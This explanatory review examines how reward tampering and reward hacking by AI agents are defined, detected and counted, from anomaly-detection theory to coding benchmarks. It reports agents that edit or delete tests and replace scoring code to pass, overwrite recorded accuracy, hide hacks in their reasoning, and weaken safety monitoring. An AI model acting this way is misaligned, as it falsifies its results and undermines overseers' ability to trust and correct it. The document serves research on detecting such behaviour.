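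A trusted set might contain 10,000 images of a clean floor. In 9,980 of them the robot had only scrubbed the floor, in 15 it had also wiped the lens, and in 5 a photograph was covering the lens without anyone noticing. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the test can leave out reasons that account for at most 10 images, so it correctly flags the photograph and accepts the wiped lens.

If the photograph had been there in 20 of the images, and scrubbing alone had accounted for 9,965, the same test would accept the photograph as normal. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.002 would flag the photograph, but also the wiped lens. The rule separates common reasons from rare ones, so the designers have to make sure that the bad reasons are rare. Setting $\varepsilon$, like setting the limit on corrupt states in the 2017 model of corrupted rewards, doesn't require listing the bad cases, but it does require knowing roughly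 how many there are.

The test can also raise false alarms when there are many honest reasons for the same outcome. The Center gives the example of a diamond that might stay visible for any of a billion equally common reasons. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, any one of these reasons could trigger an alarm.

### The seven cases

The test sorts the robot's seven acts differently depending on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. In the following table, the trusted set contains only images from a robot that scrubs by daylight, with a clean lens and the camera pointing at the middle of the room. The narrow explanation for a clean image is that daylight from the middle of the floor reached the camera through a lens nobody had touched. The broad explanation is that light from some part of the floor reached the camera.

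| What the robot does before the clean image | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scrubs the floor | Usual | Usual |
| 2. Turns the camera to a clean corner | Flagged | Usual |
| 3. Wipes the lens | Flagged | Usual |
| 4. Switches on the lamp | Flagged | Usual |
| 5. Hangs a photograph in front of the camera | Flagged | Flagged |
| 6. Tapes the photograph to the lens | Flagged | Flagged |
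| 7. Overwrites the image file | Flagged | Flagged |

The narrow explanation flags the harmless lamp because the trusted set contains no lamplight. The broad one sorts the lamp and the photographs correctly, but it accepts the turned camera even if the owner wanted the robot to watch the middle of the room. Both explanations fit every trusted image, so the examples can't determine which to use. In a real network, the division would have to come from the structure of the computation and might match neither explanation. The designers would still need something like the camera's intended range to tell whether the result was right.

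Either explanation flags a photograph over the lens even when the floor is clean, a case that comparing the true and observed rewards would miss. But the test would also flag the photograph if a draught had put it there, so it detects a corrupted reading without showing whether the agent caused it.

### Two sensors and half-finished plans

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the problem with the lamp also arises in its own example. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, a clever new defence would look as suspicious as a tampered camera. The Center proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a robber, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a robber who fools both sensors produces good readings that no longer depend on the diamond.

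The test is therefore to find the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet. It uses the explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new case, while still accounting for their agreement in the trusted set and for each new reading separately. If the diamond is safe, even this explanation has to include the diamond as a common cause of both readings. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the explanation can account for each reading separately and leave their agreement unexplained.

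The cleaning robot could have a second sensor that detects grit under its wheels. With the lamp on and the floor clean, both readings would come from the clean floor, but not if a photograph covered the lens and a cover blocked the grit sensor. The Center expected this approach to depend on details of its account of explanations, and mostly set it aside until it had worked those out.

Another possible sign of tampering is that the sensor readings conflict when a plan is only half finished. If an AI has tampered with only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. A half-finished defence may also lose the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. One proposal is to delete parts of an AI's plan and check whether the predicted readings become inconsistent. Roger and colleagues based their probe for evidence of tampering on a similar idea.

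They concede that the test fails when somebody else is tampering. For example, a robber might try to steal the diamond and fool four cameras while the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If we delete the AI's defence of the diamond and of two cameras, the two cameras it still defends show an empty vault and the other two show a diamond. The test would flag the full plan even though it was honest.

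### The 2025 criticism

A researcher who had left the Center raised this objection in a detailed 2025 criticism of the programme. The researcher also pointed out that an AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Carrying out only half of that plan might achieve nothing, and so leave no inconsistent readings.

The critic also objected more broadly that unfamiliar but harmless events may be impossible to distinguish from tampering. In the critic's example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place, but no trusted example contained such robots, so it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. The critic suspected that even a new type of drill might cause a false alarm, whereas others at the Center expected this only with stranger events. The critic added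 that there was little to disagree about, since nobody had an algorithm or a clear idea of what one would look like, and found the lack of an algorithm more worrying than any theoretical obstacle.

The Center often studied an easier problem in which "anomaly" has a clear meaning. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where their answers differ. The detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. The critic doubted that even this was possible in general. A good chess program and a search of every line of play often choose the same move, but their computations may have no matching parts that would explain why. If that is right, an exact definition of an anomaly doesn't guarantee a practical way to detect one.

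The critic also questioned what counts as a reason when an AI has hidden aims. An AI that behaved well in training only to gain power later might betray its owners for the same reason it once obeyed them. Similarly, if the cleaning robot has always wanted a pleasing image, it has the same motive for scrubbing the floor as for taping up the photograph, even though the images have different causes. A detector that looked for a change of motive would therefore miss the photograph.

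A researcher still at the Center replied that the series had described the plan and the common objections well. The researcher personally thought the best case for the work was a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the current target as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Meeting that target would make the explanations more useful, but the designers would still have to decide which reasons were acceptable.

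### Later experiments

Researchers have tested practical detectors without a full theory of explanation. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" language models to answer accurately when a question mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. A simple detector separated the two kinds of behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later found, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), that detectors worked well on some tasks but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses.

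One obstacle is that researchers can't yet reliably identify the mechanisms they want to compare. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that a common family of tools identifies the active features in a network but not the active mechanisms.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that works without identifying mechanisms. It makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on every example. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags an output if its loss doesn't rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

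They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four other detectors. This is strong evidence that trusted examples can reveal a second mechanism in a model, but weaker evidence about tampering, because people had planted each backdoor and the researchers knew which examples were free of it.

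Versions of both problems with the seven cases also appeared in the experiments. In a test on images, one variant's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 percent of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack, much as a photograph in the trusted set would help later photographs pass. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. A slightly modified version of the method also picked out images that were merely unlike the trusted ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. This helps to find unfamiliar inputs, but a robot's owner would have to examine each one to tell whether it was a photograph or a lamp.

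## How experiments with language models label tampering

To report how often agents tamper, researchers need a rule for counting, even without a general definition. An early example with language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models in environments with rewards that were easy to game and found that this gaming could generalise to tampering with the models' own reward. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) cites that study as a basis for a category that covers changes to reward code, guard tests and protected files.

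Some later experimenters designed tasks around a forbidden act that a program could record. Others let agents work freely and classified the agents' actions afterwards.

### A grade and a reset

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a model does a task and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. The formal definition starts from *task-focused* actions, which affect the observation $o$ only through the state $s'$ that they lead to:

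$$O(o\mid s',a)=O(o\mid s').$$

Wireheading means choosing an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit its direct effect on the observation. For example, if the state includes only the room, scrubbing the floor is task-focused, but overwriting the image file is not.

Suppose a wireheading action always earns the maximum reward of 1, and task-focused actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average. The study proves that starting with a wireheading action then gives an expected return at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ higher than starting with a task-focused one. Later steps can't make up the first loss, because an agent that wireheads at every step already gets the maximum reward each time.

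The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which graded their own work on arithmetic, film reviews and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition the model's grade was its reward, and in another the reward came from an external score. The study measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries this was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. The two conditions differed only in whether the grade set the reward, so the extra 0.37 is good evidence that control over the reward caused inflation.

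It is less clear which individual grades were wireheading. The formal definition does not separate honest grades from false ones, because both set the observation equally directly, and the inflation figure is an average. The study also measured a summary's accuracy by its ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference text. A good summary in different words scores poorly, so even a fair grader would show some inflation. The study attributes the inflation of 0.55 to overconfidence, but the choice of score may explain part of it.

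Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used small grid-world agents instead of language models, and gave them an explicit tamper action. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's *drive* $D$ was the sum of their squares, initially 0.75, and any fall in the drive was a reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards cannot add up to more than the starting drive:

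$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75.$$

The agent also earned a reward for its main task, which was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. One of its seven actions normally did nothing, but in the tamper version it reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself. Because the reset was built in, Metoyer chose in advance which variables were the input and which act changed them improperly, and the program could then count every use. But an agent could also relieve a need by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. Metoyer calls this "farming" and treats it as reward hacking, since the agent exploits events in the world. Both tricks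 lower a need without progress on the task, but they fall into different categories because of where Metoyer set the boundary between them.

Even an exact count of resets did not give a good label. Metoyer called an agent a "tamperer" if it averaged at least one reset per episode, and a "tamper-looper" if it averaged more than five. All 80 runs met both conditions. But an agent acting at random would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode, and the episodes in these runs averaged more than 600 steps. Across the four settings, the median run used the reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, and in two settings it was below the 14 percent expected by chance. Metoyer therefore concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper.

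The threshold is also misleading for successful agents. The best policy resets its needs once or twice and still reaches the goal, so it would count as a tamperer. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the task in all 20 runs, but 7 of those runs still met the threshold.

### Editing the tests

Coding agents often work in a folder that also contains the tests or scoring script for their work. They may only have to edit a text file to change what the score depends on.

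Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve machine-learning models and kept a trusted copy of the scoring code. They count *evaluator tampering* when the agent has changed the scoring script and the reported score differs from the trusted one. REALab similarly compares the reward written with the reward read, but here a difference in scores alone does not count as tampering. In a control condition where the agent changed nothing, the scores differed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They label such episodes inconclusive.

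The experiment uses a looser rule for attempts, counting any proposed change to the scoring script. Agents asked only to improve the score made such an attempt in half of their episodes. Under this rule, fixing a bug in the script would also count as an attempt to tamper. The looser rule probably made little difference here, because tampering also succeeded in half of the episodes when the script was unprotected. The two models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

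*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) defines tampering with acceptance checks more narrowly. The agent must modify the tests, the scoring code or something they depend on, so that the checks pass "while the task remains unsolved". In one of its examples, a model replaced an evaluator with a program that accepts every submission. An agent that solves the task and also disables the tests does not meet the definition, even though the tests could no longer detect a failure. By the same reasoning, taping a photograph over the lens would not count as tampering if the floor happened to be clean.

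In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one case, a correct function returns 2 but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent that did so could not pass, so they counted every passing submission as cheating without inspecting it. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time.

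"Cheating" here covers four strategies. An agent can edit the tests, or it can corrupt the comparison a test relies on by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. It can also count how often the test calls its function and vary the answer, or write a special case for each test. These last two strategies leave the test working as written, so they are gaming rather than tampering. On tasks with self-contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, whereas GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four strategies. Two models with the same cheating rate may therefore tamper at very different rates.

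*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard problems from programming contests. Agents could solve most of them honestly. The paper counts an agent as reward hacking if the agent writes the expected answers into its program, reads them from the test file, or changes the tests to make them easier to pass. It puts *heuristic solutions* in a separate category. An example is a program that solves small inputs properly but returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right.

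Whether heuristic solutions count as reward hacking has a large effect on the results. With GPT-5 as the judge, 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs were reward hacking in the strict sense. Including heuristic solutions raised the figure to 25.3 percent.

The following table applies the four rules to the same acts:

| What the agent does | *Who Grades the Agent?* | Atinafu and Cohen | Gabor and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
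|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the scoring code with a program that accepts everything | Tampering | Tampering | Reward hacking | Cheating |
| Writes the expected answers into its own program | Not tampering with checks | Not evaluator tampering | Reward hacking | Cheating |
| Edits the tests although its solution passes the originals | Not tampering with checks | Attempted tampering | Reward hacking | Cannot arise |
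| Corrects a faulty test that rejects a correct solution | Not tampering with checks | Attempted tampering | Reward hacking, but disputed | Cheating |

### Repaired and deleted tests

The third act in the table comes from *EvilGenie*. Google's Gemini agent ran the tests, failed, and edited the testing script, apparently to fix a supposed error in how the script handled input and output. The edit also removed the time limit. The agent's final program passed the original script, but Gabor and colleagues still classed the case as reward hacking. Their classification seems right if the edit is judged by what the script responds to, because without a time limit the script could no longer reject a slow program, even though this one was fast enough.

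Gemini also deleted the testing script after passing the tests in about 3 percent of the ordinary problems. All of these solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training had taught the agent to clean up test files it had written itself. They call the deletions misaligned because a user would not expect or want them, but they do not count them as reward hacking because the deletions did not help the agent pass.

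Cases with faulty tests are harder to classify. In nine of the 154 problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote expected answers into its program in four of these nine, but in only 0.7 percent of the others. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that faulty tests can cause much of what researchers count as hacking.

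Some of these hacks may be improvements. Gabor and colleagues say that changing a test so that it accepts every correct answer could reasonably be considered benign or desirable. They make a similar point about *ImpossibleBench*, where many of the recorded hacks corrected a wrong test. Such a repair is like wiping a dirty lens, because the test then distinguishes good programs from bad ones better. It counts as cheating because the agents were told not to change the tests.

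### How far judges agree

When a rule needs interpretation, researchers often ask people or language models to apply it. They commonly report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), judges decided whether an agent's written reasoning acknowledged a confirmed hack or hid or disguised it. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87.3 percent of 150 cases, but kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.699. Because most cases were labeled not deceptive, the two would agree about 58 percent of the time by chance. Judges can agree on most cases and still report noticeably different rates of deception. GPT-5.5 called 35.4 percent of all 491 hacks deceptive, while the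 annotator called 24 percent of the 150 deceptive.

People also disagree, even about simulated cases. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had a language model generate coding sessions and three software engineers review them. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.776 on whether a session contained a hack and 0.820 on the type of hack. The 54 types range from modifying tests to flooding a program with comments. The engineers rejected more of the samples in subjective categories, such as gaming a limit on a program's complexity. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent at detecting hacks when shown one session at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. The score combines accuracy on hacked and honest sessions, so missed hacks and false alarms both lower it.

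*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in a way that can include agents that tampered with nothing. The agents were given a read-only scoring program and data with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The shortcut failed on a hidden test with new users or devices. A submission counted as reward hacking if it scored well on the public test but failed to serve the intended objective, whether the agent had exploited the shortcut deliberately or arrived at it through ordinary optimisation.

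Two model judges agreed on 93.6 percent of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872. Both read the same instructions and could have misapplied them in the same way, so their agreement does not prove they were right, but the study also checked them against human annotations. The two judges agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.52, on a task whose labels were coin flips. Agents on that task often read the test answers, which their instructions forbade. Prasad and colleagues told the judges that reading the answers was not in itself hacking if the submitted program did not use them.

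A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 missed no known hack on ordinary problems and raised one false alarm. It missed two hacks on a problem with an incorrect test, probably because it saw the program but not the tests, so code written deliberately to pass the bad test looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues reviewed only some of the unflagged runs by hand, so other hacks may have gone unnoticed. In *ImpossibleBench*, model monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects.

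### Labels without intent

Wang and colleagues try to make labels depend only on what changed. They study agents that improve themselves by rewriting their *harness*, the software that runs the model, tests new versions and keeps the best. One such agent added two lines of code that overwrote its recorded accuracy with 1.0. Their scheme gives an edit two labels, one for the part of the harness where something went wrong and one for which of seven obligations the edit broke. The obligations include measuring what the score is supposed to measure, recording results faithfully and staying within permitted access. An observer should be able to apply both labels by comparing the harness before and after the edit, without considering what the model intended or whether it benefited.

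The labelling rules avoid the need to infer an agent's intent, but they count accidents. An edit that drops some test results from a record leaves it incomplete, whether the agent wanted a better score or made a mistake. The paper's general description of harness tampering refers to a rise in measured performance without a real gain in ability, but the labelling rules can also count an edit that lowers the agent's score.

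To test automatic auditors, Wang and colleagues had a model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair appeared in the same place and seemed to have the same aim, but only one broke an obligation. GPT-5.6 Luna, the auditor they later used on real agents, distinguished tampering from its harmless counterpart with 89.6 percent accuracy. It named the right obligation for only 52.3 percent of the tampering edits, so a model may recognise tampering much more reliably than it can identify which obligation was broken.

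Luna then flagged tampering in every self-improving system that Wang and colleagues examined, from 18 percent of iterations in one to 85 percent in another. These rates are uncertain because a single iteration can contain many edits. When Luna wasn't shown where to look, it wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless inserted edits. If errors at that rate were independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a probability of $1-0.937^{10}$, or about 48 percent, of at least one false finding. Ordinary edits may cause fewer errors, since the inserted ones resembled tampering. Luna also missed about a quarter of the planted cases, which would make the true rates higher.

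### Laboratories' definitions

AI companies report similar behaviour in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models, but their categories differ from the researchers'. According to *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a review of 13 of Anthropic's cards, the company defines reward hacking as finding a shortcut that technically satisfies the rules of a task but violates its intent. This definition covers both gaming and tampering.

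Even when a definition is published, it may not be clear what a reported rate counts. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that a classifier flagged 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on tasks chosen because they invite reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues point out that the card doesn't make clear whether this includes heuristic solutions. The 14 percent falls between their own two figures for the same model, 4.5 and 25.3 percent, although the tasks also differed.

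Different sources may also give the same act different labels. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as "overeager behavior", along with making sweeping changes for a local fix. The card reports reward-hacking evaluations separately, including a rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when the prompt discouraged hacking. Gabor and colleagues would count deleting a failing test as reward hacking. A reader who compared only the reward-hacking rates could therefore miss some of the tampering the card describes.

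OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels reasoning as well as behaviour. Its category "verbalized metagaming" covers cases where a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem, includes reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. This may give early warning of tampering, but the two have to be counted separately, because a model can reason about grading without changing any test and could edit a test without mentioning the grader.

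### Permission

Several of these disagreements are about what the agent had permission to do. If the cleaning robot's owner asks it to cover the camera lens while they paint the ceiling, the camera stops responding to the floor, just as it would with a photograph over the lens, but the robot has not tampered with it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. If the instructions had given that permission, the same changes would have been authorised maintenance.

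Instructions can also conflict. In one part of *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under the loosest prompt and 1 percent of the time under the strictest. Under the loosest prompt, an agent that wrote a special case for the bad test was counted as cheating, although it was obeying one of two incompatible instructions.

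An agent can be allowed to change something without being allowed to change it in every way. Wang and colleagues studied agents that were supposed to rewrite their own harnesses, including the code that scored and recorded their results. An agent that replaced its accuracy with 1.0 may have stayed within its permitted access, but the record was still false. This is why authorisation is only one of the seven obligations Wang and colleagues list.
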